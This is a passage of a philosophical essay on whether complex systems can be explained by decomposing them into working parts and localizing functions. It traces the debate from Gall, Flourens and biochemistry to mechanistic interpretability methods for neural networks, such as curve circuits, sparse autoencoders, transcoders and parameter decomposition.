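Gall claimed that he had discovered the functions of the brain independently of its anatomy, and that the anatomy only confirmed them. The nineteenth-century anatomist Bernhard von Gudden gave nearly the opposite advice: "Anatomy first, and then physiology; but if physiology first, then not without anatomy." *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (Bechtel and Mundale, 1997) uses this quotation as an epigraph.

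Defenders of the strategy want researchers to study behaviour and the brain together. Psychologists can rule out many accounts of how people perform a task by studying behaviour, but Ylikoski points out that several mechanisms could still produce the same behaviour. Knowledge of the brain eliminates some of them. A neuroscientist with no psychological theory, though, would not know what to look for. Discoveries about the brain can also guide psychologists. Research on monkeys' brains, for instance, unexpectedly suggested that one visual system identifies objects and another locates them, and psychologists then began to look for the same division in behaviour.

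Bechtel and Abrahamsen add that a failure to match parts with operations can be a reason to doubt that one or the other exists. But biologists wrongly doubted the existence of the Golgi apparatus until the 1960s, when they had solid information about what it did. A part may have no known operation only because nobody has found a way to observe what it does. A match is much stronger evidence than a failure to match, because a structure seen under a microscope and a route traced by following proteins are unlikely to coincide by accident.

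### Redescribing what the system does

If localizations keep failing, researchers may have misdescribed the activity they are trying to explain. Ylikoski notes that they usually take their first description from common sense or an earlier theory, and that both are open to revision. Biochemists made a similar revision when they stopped regarding fermentation as a way of making alcohol and began to see it as a way of storing energy.

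Ylikoski's own example is vision, and it comes from the philosophers Robert Cummins, Pierre Poirier and Martin Roth. They suggest that there may be no visual system that constructs the three-dimensional scene a person consciously sees, although it seems obvious that there is one. There may be only a "motley crew" of modules that work more or less independently. Most of them would run quick loops from perception to action and contribute nothing to the conscious scene. A researcher who tried to find each module's role in building the scene would fail repeatedly, and would do better to study how each module contributes to action.

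Redescription is also the easiest step to abuse, since one can save almost any localization by changing the description of what the part is supposed to do. But in fermentation, the new description had a benefit that others could check. Once biochemists were tracking energy and phosphate, Needham could see that the amounts did not balance and predict a second source of ATP.

### Carrying the strategy to neural networks

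Many tools for explaining AI answer one narrow question at a time. LIME, for example, builds a simple approximation of a classifier to show which features of an input counted most towards the result. Other tools calculate how an input would have to change to change the decision, which could help someone whose loan application a bank's software has rejected. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, call this a "divide-and-conquer strategy", meaning that it divides up the questions rather than the network itself. They argue that the answers, however numerous, do not explain how the network works as a whole, so nobody can use them to predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation.

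CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, may classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this weakness. A tool that shows which part of the picture is important would highlight the label, but would not explain why the label outweighs the apple. Researchers who examined the inside of the network found neurons that respond to both images and written words, which made the error easy to explain and predict.

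Kästner and Crook conclude that researchers should study a complex trained network as biologists study an organism. A research community would divide the network's behaviour into simpler functions, look for the parts that perform them, intervene on those parts and revise its ideas, combining many methods over a long period. This takes far more work than running a single tool, and they accept that it may be worthwhile only where much is at stake. Some AI researchers had already begun, including Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who set out in *Zoom In* to find algorithms by studying the connections between neurons.

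Although the brain is still poorly understood, Kästner and Crook argue that neural networks are easier to investigate. They point out that researchers know every weight and all the training data, can perform any experiment with complete precision, and can design networks that are easier to study. These advantages don't show that a network divides into working parts, but they make mistakes easier to discover, which is essential to a strategy of starting with simple localizations and correcting them. Biochemists kept methylglyoxal in their schemes for twenty years, whereas an investigator can remove a component from a network and measure the effect almost immediately.

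*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) adds a third strategy, recomposition, to decomposition and localization. The researcher assembles the parts and operations into a working model and checks whether it reproduces the original behaviour. This is useful because decomposition tends to understate interactions, and a model that omits an important interaction should fail to reproduce the behaviour.

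Rabiza also answers philosophers who doubt that a neural network is a mechanism. They argue that a network is mathematics that can run on many kinds of hardware, and that a complete mechanistic explanation would have to include the physical details. Rabiza replies that describing the functional parts is enough for most purposes. A Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, has parts with definite jobs even if nobody builds one.

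### The hand-built curve detectors

Kästner and Crook's main example, and one of Rabiza's two, is a set of ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each neuron detects curves at a different orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how the network computes these responses using about 50,000 weights across five layers.

For each neuron in the early layers, the team generated an image that activated it strongly. They used these images to sort the neurons into families, such as detectors of edges, lines and curves. They then followed the weights backwards from the curve neurons to the input. The earliest neurons respond to edges at particular angles. Later neurons combine the edges into lines and slight curves, and the curve neurons combine those. A neuron that detects an arch, for example, has positive weights from detectors of rising lines on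 the left, level lines at the top and falling lines on the right. The other curve neurons use roughly the same arrangement in rotated form, so understanding one of them is enough to understand most of what the others do.

The neurons might instead have been detecting particular curved objects that were common in the training pictures. To test this, the team showed the network artificial curves. Kästner and Crook report that the neurons responded to the curves regardless of their colour or whether they were filled in.

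Finally, the team built their own curve detectors, which Olah calls a "clean room reimplementation" in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. A small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, following the scheme the team had worked out instead of copying the trained weights. The hand-built neurons responded to artificial curves of various sizes and orientations much as the natural ones did, but unlike the natural ones, they do not cope with changes in colour and texture.

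Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, meaning one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed. It is more demanding than looking at a few pictures and labelling a neuron a curve detector. But a working model shows only that its scheme is one way to get the result. Neuberg's scheme for fermentation also accounted for every atom in turning sugar into alcohol, but yeast does not use it. The curve scheme has better support because the team had traced it in the original network's weights before rebuilding it. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a strong case that the network detects the shape of a curve in this way. They don't explain how it still detects curves when colour and texture vary, which some of the 50,000 weights must also make possible.

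Later work has corrected the account, as defenders of the strategy would expect. The team had mostly treated single neurons as the parts. The assumption that each feature has its own neuron was simple and useful, but incomplete. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that searches for features spread over several neurons, and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the original set. Gorton also split some neurons that respond to unrelated things into features that are easier to interpret.

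There is also some evidence that the scheme extends beyond InceptionV1. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes line detectors that combine into curve detectors in a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture. This fits Kästner and Crook's expectation that discoveries about one network will often carry over to others, which would make the research less work than it first appears.

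Curves are a favourable case, though, because they are familiar and easy to draw, and the network detects them close to its input. Olah estimated that researchers understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80 percent of those in the early layers. This implies much lower coverage in the later layers, where the network distinguishes dogs from cars. Some neurons also respond to unrelated things, which Olah listed as an open problem.

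People may lack concepts for what some deeper neurons detect. Kästner and Crook reply that scientists can invent new ones, and Olah describes a neuron that seemed mysterious until researchers saw that it responds to boundaries between fine and coarse detail. But Rabiza thinks some features may be too subtle or abstract for people to grasp.

In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah suggests that researchers might begin with tiny portions of a network and gradually extend them. This would work best if the account of a small portion stays true as researchers study its neighbours. The approach therefore relies on near decomposability, which the curve detectors support for one small part of one network.

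### When to give up

Defenders of the strategy concede that its success in biology does not guarantee success elsewhere. Ylikoski writes that its assumptions may not hold for thought, but that a good record is better than nothing, especially when it is hard to conceive of a concrete alternative. Similarly, Kästner and Crook think that neural networks are decomposable to different degrees, and that only serious attempts to decompose a given network will show how decomposable it is.

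A harder problem is that the strategy can seem immune to evidence, if a successful localization supports it and a failed one is informative. The psychologist William Uttal raised doubts of this kind about brain imaging in *The New Phrenology* (2001). According to *The Limits of Neuro-Talk* (The New Atlantis, 2008), he showed that psychologists' lists of the basic mental operations have not converged over time. This is a serious objection because the lists should grow more alike if researchers are steadily correcting their decompositions. In *Response to Bechtel and Lloyd* (2002), Uttal observes that he and Bechtel agree that nobody has established whether the mind has modules. They disagree about what scientists should do in the meantime.

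Ylikoski says that if localizations fail "again and again", researchers should start to worry about whether the system is nearly decomposable, but he doesn't say how many failures would be enough. He thinks the study of cognition has not reached that point, because the field is young and constant failures are to be expected. He adds that the evidence already rules out the most extreme alternative, a brain whose parts are all interchangeable, and that nobody knows how to study such a system. He concludes that we learn more from the failures of simple hypotheses than by "worshipping the mysteries of complexity".

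This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abandon the strategy and has nothing to replace it with. It is a weaker reply to Uttal, because the lack of another method is not evidence that the parts exist. A better rule would be to judge each correction by whether it predicts anything new, and to treat a long run of corrections that don't as a reason to stop. Wernicke's correction predicted a disorder that neurologists could look for. The supporters of methylglyoxal explained why living yeast could not ferment it, but their explanation predicted nothing new.

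With neural networks it is possible to be more exact, as a recent failure shows. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests circuits located in CLIP. When the researchers kept only a circuit and suppressed all the other features, the output was almost as weak as if they had suppressed everything, and no better than with a random circuit of the same size. When they then restored the most active 3 to 4 percent of the other features, the output returned almost to full strength. With a random circuit in place of the real one, restoring any number of the other features did not help.

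The complete experiment suggests that the circuit is indispensable but depends on a few other components, which the researchers can now look for. The first result alone would have suggested that the localization was worthless. Researchers can also measure how badly a localization has failed by how much of the rest of the network they have to restore before the located part works. A circuit that needs another 4 percent of the network still narrows the search a great deal, though it would hardly be a localization if it needed half.

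Testing Uttal's point about convergence requires a similar measure across a whole field. *MIB* (2025) proposes a shared benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms and concepts in neural networks, because researchers had often compared methods using improvised tests and could not tell which ones were real advances. If scores stayed low for years while the methods kept changing, defenders of the strategy would find it hard to keep attributing the poor results to the field being young.

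## The case that densely connected systems do not divide into working parts

Correcting a failed localization makes sense only if the system has working parts to find. Holists, the critics of decomposition, argue that some systems have none, because their elements interact so much that no element has a function of its own. Physiologists made this argument about the brain two hundred years ago, and critics now make it about artificial neural networks.

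### Flourens's birds

In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens tested Gall's map of the brain by cutting away parts of the brains of living animals, many of them birds, and watching what they could still do. Gall had made the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, the seat of physical love. A pigeon without a cerebellum could see and hear but staggered when it tried to walk. A pigeon without its cerebral hemispheres sat still and ignored the grain in front of it, though it flew when thrown into the air.

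Gall had placed nearly all his other faculties in the hemispheres, so if he was right, damage to different parts of them should have had different effects. Flourens sliced tissue from the front, back, top or sides of animals' hemispheres and found that the location made no difference. Animals that lost a little tissue soon behaved normally, while those that lost more declined in all their abilities together. Those that recovered one ability recovered the others at the same time. Flourens concluded that the hemispheres act as a single unit.

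This was good evidence against Gall's separate organs, but weaker evidence against any division at all. Suppose one area of the hemispheres recognizes grain, another judges its distance and a third starts the pecking movement. A bird that loses any of these areas will fail to eat, so an observer who records only whether it eats will see no difference between them. The recoveries are also ambiguous. *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery* points out that a self-regulating system tends to conceal what its parts contribute, because it restores normal behaviour after a disturbance. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig found differences between areas of the cortex that Flourens's cuts had not revealed. In dogs, a weak current at particular spots moved particular muscles on the opposite side of the body.

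Flourens himself localized the coordination of movement in the cerebellum, so his holism applied to the cerebral hemispheres and not to the brain as a whole.

### Networks as a limiting case

Bechtel and Richardson accepted that decomposition and localization would fail for some systems. Chapter 9 of *Discovering Complexity*, on "emergent" phenomena in interconnected networks, discusses parallel distributed processing, an approach from the 1980s that models thought with networks of simple units working simultaneously. The chapter ends with a section on mechanistic explanation without functional decomposition and localization. Such an explanation is still mechanistic because the network's units and connections produce its behaviour, even though nobody can divide that behaviour into subtasks and assign one to each unit.

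A tiny memory network shows how this can happen. It has four units and stores three patterns:

A = (1, 1, 1, 1)

B = (1, −1, 1, −1)

C = (1, 1, −1, −1)

To set the weight from one unit to another, we multiply the two units' values in each pattern, add the three products and divide by four. The weight from unit 1 to unit 2 is (1 − 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.25. Unit 1 also has a weight to itself, (1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. Each pattern contributes to all sixteen weights. If we feed in any of the patterns and each unit adds up what it receives, the network returns that pattern exactly.

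Now we silence unit 1, so that it sends nothing. We measure how well the network recalls a pattern by multiplying the output by the pattern, entry by entry, and taking the average. Perfect recall scores 1.

| Pattern fed in | Output with unit 1 silenced | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 1.25 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.25, −1.25, 0.75, −0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.25, 0.75, −1.25, −0.75 | 0.75 |

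Silencing one unit lowers every pattern's score by a quarter but leaves its signs intact. The three scores are the same whichever unit is silenced, and silencing any two units lowers them all to 0.5. Removing units one at a time would therefore never reveal a particular place where pattern A is stored. Flourens reported similar effects from damage to the cerebral hemispheres.

Pattern A can still be separated from the others. It contributes exactly 0.25 to each of the sixteen weights, so if we subtract 0.25 from all of them, the network returns zeros for A and still recalls B and C perfectly. This is easy because we stored the patterns ourselves and chose ones that don't interfere with each other. Nobody has a list of the patterns stored in a large trained network. But the example shows that evenly spread damage, the kind of result Flourens reported, is evidence only against dividing the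 system into the parts the investigator removed. Some other division may still work.

A process that rewards only results need not produce any separable parts. Pöyhönen and a colleague demonstrated this with a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates evolution by varying a set of designs and keeping the most successful. It can produce designs without functional modularity, in which the overall task does not break down into simpler subtasks. This is relevant to trained networks because training also rewards only the output, but it does not show that such designs are usual.

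### Watt's governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder offered a different argument in 1995, based on the governor, a device that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. An engineer could do this with a computer that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the target, calculates a correction, adjusts the steam valve and starts again. Each step could be the job of a homunculus, Daniel Dennett's name for an imaginary little agent with one task. Watt's governor has no such steps. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two weighted arms on hinges. As the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage closes the valve. As it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

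Van Gelder's point is that the arms and the engine influence each other continuously. The equation for the arms is:

acceleration of θ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g / l) sin θ − r × (rate of change of θ)

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction at the hinges. The first term swings the arms outwards, the second pulls them down and the third slows them. The angle also sets the valve, which changes ω, so the angle and the engine speed each depend on the other. Van Gelder suggested that thinking may be more like this than like a sequence of computations.

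Bechtel replies that the governor has parts with distinct jobs. The valve controls the steam, the flywheel turns at some speed, and the arms convert that speed into an angle that a linkage can use. The equation supports this. When the arms hold steady, it reduces to cos θ = g / (l × (nω)²). A spindle turning 50 times a minute holds half-metre arms at about 44 degrees, and one turning 60 times a minute holds them at about 60 degrees. An engineer could take the governor off the engine, drive the spindle with a motor and measure the same angles.

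Some behaviour does arise only when parts are combined. An engine with a governor sometimes "hunts", meaning its speed swings above and below the target, although neither the engine at a fixed valve setting nor the governor at a fixed speed would do so. To predict hunting, an engineer has to solve the equations for both together. But the equations for each part stay the same when the parts are connected, which is White's condition for decomposing a system with feedback.

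As Bechtel acknowledges, van Gelder was also right that the jobs of the governor's parts do not correspond to the steps of the computer program. No part compares the speed with a target, so a researcher who assumed that regulating speed requires a comparison would not find a part that makes it. The researcher would have started with the wrong list of operations. Bechtel draws the same lesson for brains, and cites the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's advice to look for a neural logic instead of a linguistic one.

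Another critic, the psychologist Guy van Orden, attacked the evidence used to separate mental operations. In a double dissociation, one patient loses ability X and keeps Y, while another loses Y and keeps X. Psychologists often infer that X and Y have separate pathways. But in 1996 David Plaut and colleagues described how damage to a single network could produce a double dissociation in reading. Bechtel accepts that a double dissociation therefore does not prove that the pathways are separate. He adds that these networks produce it only because their parts do different things, so the result does not support thoroughgoing holism. He also doubts that feedback connections in the brain exist merely to blend everything together, since they start and end in different layers of the cortex from the forward connections.

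### Context and the shape of the network

The arguments so far concern particular systems. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero (2013) make the more general claim that localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and that neuroscientists studying large brain networks have successful explanations that violate both. They think these explanations rest on the shape of the network and its behaviour over time.

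The philosopher Charles Rathkopf makes a similar argument and gives an example of such an explanation. Suppose we want to know how fast a disease will spread through a town. Two useful measures are the average number of steps between any two people in the network of contacts and how likely a person's contacts are to know one another. In a "small world" network, most contacts fall within tight groups, but a few links between groups keep the average distance short, so disease spreads quickly. Adding a few such links can speed up an epidemic without making anyone more infectious. This explanation relies on a property of the whole network, and dividing the town into people with different roles in spreading the disease would add little to it.

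Measures like these are attractive because a full description of an interacting system becomes unmanageable. Bechtel and Richardson take an example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, in which ten genes each have two versions. If the genes are inherited independently, ten numbers describe the population, one frequency for each gene. If they tend to be inherited in combinations, the description has to cover all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which takes 1,023 numbers because the frequencies sum to 1. Interaction therefore undermines a description of separate parts, but a holist still needs a summary of the whole that is short enough to use.

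The sequel, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, adds that the problem lies in the biology and is not an artefact of modelling it as a network. What a part does depends on its context, and constraints on the whole system limit what the parts can do. According to the paper, defenders of mechanistic explanation therefore face a dilemma. Their account is false of many complex systems if it requires localization and decomposition, but without that requirement it becomes hard to say how a mechanistic explanation differs from any other causal one.

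In *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation*, Zednik is willing to drop decomposition. Researchers can discover mechanisms by other means, and one of Zednik's examples is the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all of its 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections without learning how it finds its way to the source of a chemical. Eduardo Izquierdo and Shawn Lockery built a simulated worm with a small artificial circuit, then used a program that imitates evolution to adjust the connections until the worm could find the source. This produced a possible mechanism without anyone having to work it out piece by piece.

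This partly answers Ylikoski's complaint that holists have no concrete alternative, but it still relies to some extent on localization. Izquierdo and Lockery chose which kinds of sensory and motor neuron to include in the circuit partly because earlier researchers had destroyed neurons in real worms and seen what went wrong. A circuit that evolves in a simulation may also differ from the one in the worm. Finding out would require checking whether the worm's neurons do what their simulated counterparts do.

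### Parts that change their function

Burnston argues in *Getting over Atomism* that holists have refuted atomism, which is a narrower idea than decomposition. Atomism holds that each part has its own function, which can be described with little reference to the rest of the system, and that these functions explain the behaviour of the whole. An atomist can allow that a part stops working when conditions change, but not that it takes on a different function. Burnston agrees with holists that parts of complex systems do take on different functions. The alternative, contextualism, allows a part's function to change with the context. On this view, a brain is decomposable if researchers can say what each part is doing within a given context, and if different parts change their functions in different ways as the context varies.

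MT, a region of the monkey's visual cortex, is usually described as representing motion, but 94 percent of its cells also respond to depth, even when nothing moves. Stimulating them can change an animal's judgments of depth. Dividing MT into a motion area and a depth area would not help, because the same cells respond to both.

Burnston's most telling example is an experiment on the motor cortex. Ryan Canolty and colleagues trained monkeys to reach for a target with an arm and also to move a computer cursor through an electrode in the brain. The same cells contributed to both tasks, but each cell's firing followed a background electrical rhythm with one pattern of timing when the monkey reached and another when it moved the cursor. The patterns returned reliably with the tasks. So the cells had two functions, and the experimenters could tell which one they were performing at a given time.

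Burnston also describes a study in which one of Rathkopf's network measures was a step towards decomposition. People drove a passenger between shops in a virtual town and later answered questions about it. Three brain regions synchronized at 1 to 4 cycles per second when people recalled which shops were close together, and at 7 to 10 when they recalled the order of their visits. The researchers calculated how central each region was in the network, which depends on the whole pattern of connections. They then used the results to propose a division of labour, in which the medial temporal lobe coordinates the rhythm and areas of the cortex retrieve the particular items.

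This reply defeats the inference that complexity rules out the strategy, but it also makes each successful localization less informative. An atomist needs 100 descriptions for 100 parts, while a contextualist who recognizes 50 contexts may need 5,000 and cannot assume that any of them will hold in a new context. Biochemists could not have applied results from yeast juice to the living cell if the enzymes had catalyzed different reactions there.

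In the worst case, the "context" of a part is whatever all the other parts are doing, and contextualism would be no different from holism. With 100 parts that are either on or off, each part would have 2⁹⁹ such contexts. Burnston takes seriously the related worry that researchers may never be able to isolate a context if a part's function depends on what happened before, and that depends on something earlier still. Burnston treats this as an empirical question about each system, and suggests that the brain may have moments at which it resets. The question is easier to answer for a language model, which starts each new text with the same weights and no activations left over from the last one, so the history that can affect a part begins with the text.

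Contextualism is therefore useful when there are few contexts and someone can recognize them without examining the whole system, as with the monkeys' two tasks.

### The argument against dissecting AI

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott apply the holist case to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained networks by finding the neurons and circuits responsible for what they do. They argue that large models are complex systems, with countless weak interactions among their elements, and that scientists do not study such systems from the bottom up. For example, meteorologists do not track individual molecules, and few psychologists study individual neurons.

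Their evidence from inside networks is that a model often keeps much the same behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. They infer that the organization of the components matters far more than the individual components. This evidence resembles Flourens's result and has the same weakness. The layers may be interchangeable, each may make a small, specific contribution that a general test does not detect, or later layers may compensate for the loss. Only the first explanation would support holism.

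Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation were adequate, they say, the model could probably have been much smaller. This is a strong argument against explaining everything a model does in a paragraph, but a weaker one against explaining how it does one thing. A telephone directory is long because it contains many numbers, but the method for looking one up fits in a sentence. Much of a language model's size may similarly come from the amount of information it stores.

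Even so, a short explanation may leave out exceptions, and Hendrycks and Hiscott note that exceptions are often the dangerous cases. This is a drawback, but studying components can also reveal exceptions. By looking inside CLIP, researchers came to understand why a paper label stuck to an apple can make the model misidentify the apple.

Critics' most practical argument is the field's record. Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that determined a network's output, hardly changed when researchers replaced the weights in some of the network's layers with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded to other kinds when researchers tried another set of texts. A team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and those components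 did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In 2025 DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which had performed worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

Not all of these failures count against decomposition. Saliency maps never identified working parts, so their failure doesn't show that such parts are missing. The results with BERT and Chinchilla are what a contextualist would expect, and they refute the claim that each component had a single fixed role. They would favour holism if the roles kept changing with every new set of texts, but two sets are too few to tell. The record is stronger as a reason for spending less money on this research than as evidence against decomposition, because a funder can conclude that the search for parts has produced too little for the money without knowing whether the parts exist.

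Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reply that mechanisms exist at many levels. A physiologist can explain how the heart pumps by describing its chambers and valves, without mentioning molecules, and the explanation is still mechanistic. Likewise, a meteorologist who ignores molecules still divides the weather into fronts and storms.

Representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, fits this reply rather well. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or suppress them to change how the model behaves. If a working part can be scattered, as Ylikoski allows, such a pattern may be one. Linking the pattern to honesty is a direct localization, comparable to Buchner's claim about zymase. Researchers can then control the pattern,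 but they have not yet explained how the model produces honest answers.

### Evidence for and against holism

A densely connected system can still divide into working parts, depending on how strongly the parts affect one another. The macaque's visual areas, for example, are densely connected but respond to different things. Wimsatt proposed comparing the strength of interactions within subsystems to the strength of interactions between them, and Bechtel and Richardson suggest using this comparison to estimate how inaccurate a model built by decomposition is likely to be.

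An investigator can start by removing each candidate part of a trained network in turn and measuring the damage on many narrow tasks. If holism is true of those parts, removing any one of them should cause the same pattern of damage across the tasks, as in the four-unit memory. If removing one part harms arithmetic and removing another harms translation, the parts contribute different things, although they may still share much of their processing, as Plaut's network shows.

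Removing parts in pairs shows how far they depend on each other. Suppose that removing one part lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points and removing another lowers it by 3. If the two work independently, removing both should lower it by about 7. A drop of 40 would suggest that each part had been compensating for the loss of the other. A few such pairs would mean only that the network has backups. But if most pairs behaved this way, and the effects of removing three parts could not be predicted from the results for pairs, a list of each part's separate contribution would not describe the system. The description would also have to include interactions, and 100 parts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

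An investigator can test contextualism by describing what a part does on some kinds of text, predicting how removing it will affect performance on other kinds, and checking the prediction. A contextualist can accept some failed predictions, provided that the part's list of functions eventually stops growing. If every new kind of text adds another function, the holist is right about that part.

Holism is easier to refute than to confirm. If one way of dividing a network passes these tests, holism is false for the behaviour in question. But if dividing the network into single neurons fails, dividing it into attention heads, layers or directions might still succeed. The case for holism would be stronger if all of these divisions failed under methods that had already found the parts in a network deliberately built to have them.

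## The case that a network's parts can be computed from its weights

*Curve Circuits* chose neurons as its parts before tracing any connections. Gorton later found curve detectors spread over several neurons, which that choice had hidden. Some researchers now think people don't need to choose the parts in advance. They hold that training gives a network its own mechanisms, and that an algorithm can find them once someone has specified what properties a mechanism should have. People would still have to work out what each part does, but they would no longer have to guess its boundaries.

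### Methods that describe activations

The most widely used algorithms of this sort look for parts in a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that takes in the activations of the network under study and tries to reproduce them. In between, it has a wide layer of units, and a penalty during training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one input. Each unit has its own direction, so the result describes the activations as a sum of a few directions:

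activations ≈ f₁ × direction 1 + f₂ × direction 2 + f₃ × direction 3 + …

Most of the autoencoder's activations, the f's, are zero. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes the aim as discovering the concepts or "features" the network has learned. The method can work under superposition, where single neurons make poor parts. For example, if two neurons represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart, the autoencoder needs three units, one for each direction.

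Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) object in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that methods that decompose activations find "features of the activations" when researchers want "features of the model". Suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. The model's features are then red, blue, square and circle, and two of them are active for each object. A sparse autoencoder with four units will learn one unit for each combination, such as "blue square", because then only one has to be active at a time. This describes the activations accurately, but nothing later in the network uses a "blue square" feature. Researchers can't detect this mistake from the activations alone, because it depends on what the later weights do with them.

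A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so it covers more of the computation. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders to look for circuits in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes a "replacement model", in which cross-layer transcoders take the place of a language model's MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with its attention layers. Each unit in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the output of several layers. Researchers then trace individual steps through the replacement model.

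However, a transcoder usually has many more units than the layer it imitates, and often a different rule for switching them on, so it can compute things in ways the layer cannot. It may therefore match the layer's outputs using a different mechanism, just as two programs can sort the same list by different methods.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small case in which this happens. The network to be explained takes a list of numbers and removes the minus signs. It uses two neurons for each number, one for positive values and one for negative values:

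|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A transcoder trained on random lists found almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made about 5 percent of the training lists identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now developed an extra unit that responded only to this list and produced the whole answer to it, while the ordinary units shifted so that they stayed off. This let the transcoder handle a common input with one active unit instead of three, which lowered the penalty for active units. But the network itself treats each number separately, with no special response to that list.

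In the toy case, Olah got rid of the extra unit by requiring the transcoder to match how the outputs respond to small changes in the input, as well as the outputs themselves. Olah also points out that a transcoder that has to agree with the network after every layer has limited room to go wrong. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy network that computes logical functions, that they can turn a calculation of several successive steps into a sum of single steps. The outputs still match, but the transcoder no longer shows the sequence of steps, which is much of what a researcher wants to know in a complex localization.

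### Splitting the weights

Chughtai and Bushnaq suggested decomposing the weights instead, because the weights contain everything the network can do. But the weights are not enough by themselves. A commenter on their post pointed out that a classifier with the same weights could be safe or dangerous depending on what kinds of data it separates. The methods researchers have since developed divide up the weights but use a large sample of text to decide how.

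The most advanced of these is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied to a whole language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). Four of the eight researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Some of the eight helped develop two earlier versions in 2025, mainly on toy networks.

The weights of a layer form a matrix, a table of numbers with a column for each number coming in and a row for each number going out. The simplest kind is a rank-one matrix. It measures how much of the input lies along one direction, v, and adds that amount to the output along another direction, u:

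output = u × (v · input)

VPD writes every weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uᵢvᵢᵀ is the table for one subcomponent, and Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which lets VPD find mechanisms that work on features in superposition. Subcomponents from different matrices can form larger components, but Bushnaq and colleagues rarely needed to combine them because most were interpretable on their own.

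There are endlessly many ways to write a matrix as such a sum, just as 5 is 2 + 3 and also 9 − 4. VPD chooses among them by four criteria:

- Parameter faithfulness: the pieces add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: the pieces it needs are enough to produce its output, whatever happens to the others.
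- Simplicity: each piece contains as little machinery as possible.

Without the last, someone could declare the whole network to be one part and stop.

To apply these criteria, VPD must determine which subcomponents matter for a given input, so it assigns each one a causal importance between 0 and 1 at every position in a text. A subcomponent with a value of 1 has to stay, while removing one with a value of 0, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of the knowledge that Paris is the capital of France, which should be removable from the weights without harm when the text is about something else. Testing every subcomponent separately at every position would take too long, so VPD trains a second neural network to predict the importances from the first network's activations.

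All this assumes that most of a network's mechanisms are idle most of the time. This differs from Simon's near decomposability, which concerns how strongly parts interact. In VPD, two mechanisms can interact strongly whenever both are in use, as long as they are not always in use together. If a network used all its mechanisms on every input, the method could not distinguish them. The LessWrong post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer that are all active at every position of every text.

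People no longer guess which parts a network has, but the algorithm still depends on their guess about what counts as a part. It is therefore still a heuristic in Bechtel and Richardson's sense, and prone to systematic errors.

### Why every combination of removals counts

The third criterion is much stricter than it may look. A tiny matrix with two inputs and two outputs shows why it has to be. The matrix doubles the first number and triples the second:

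W = [2 0; 0 3]

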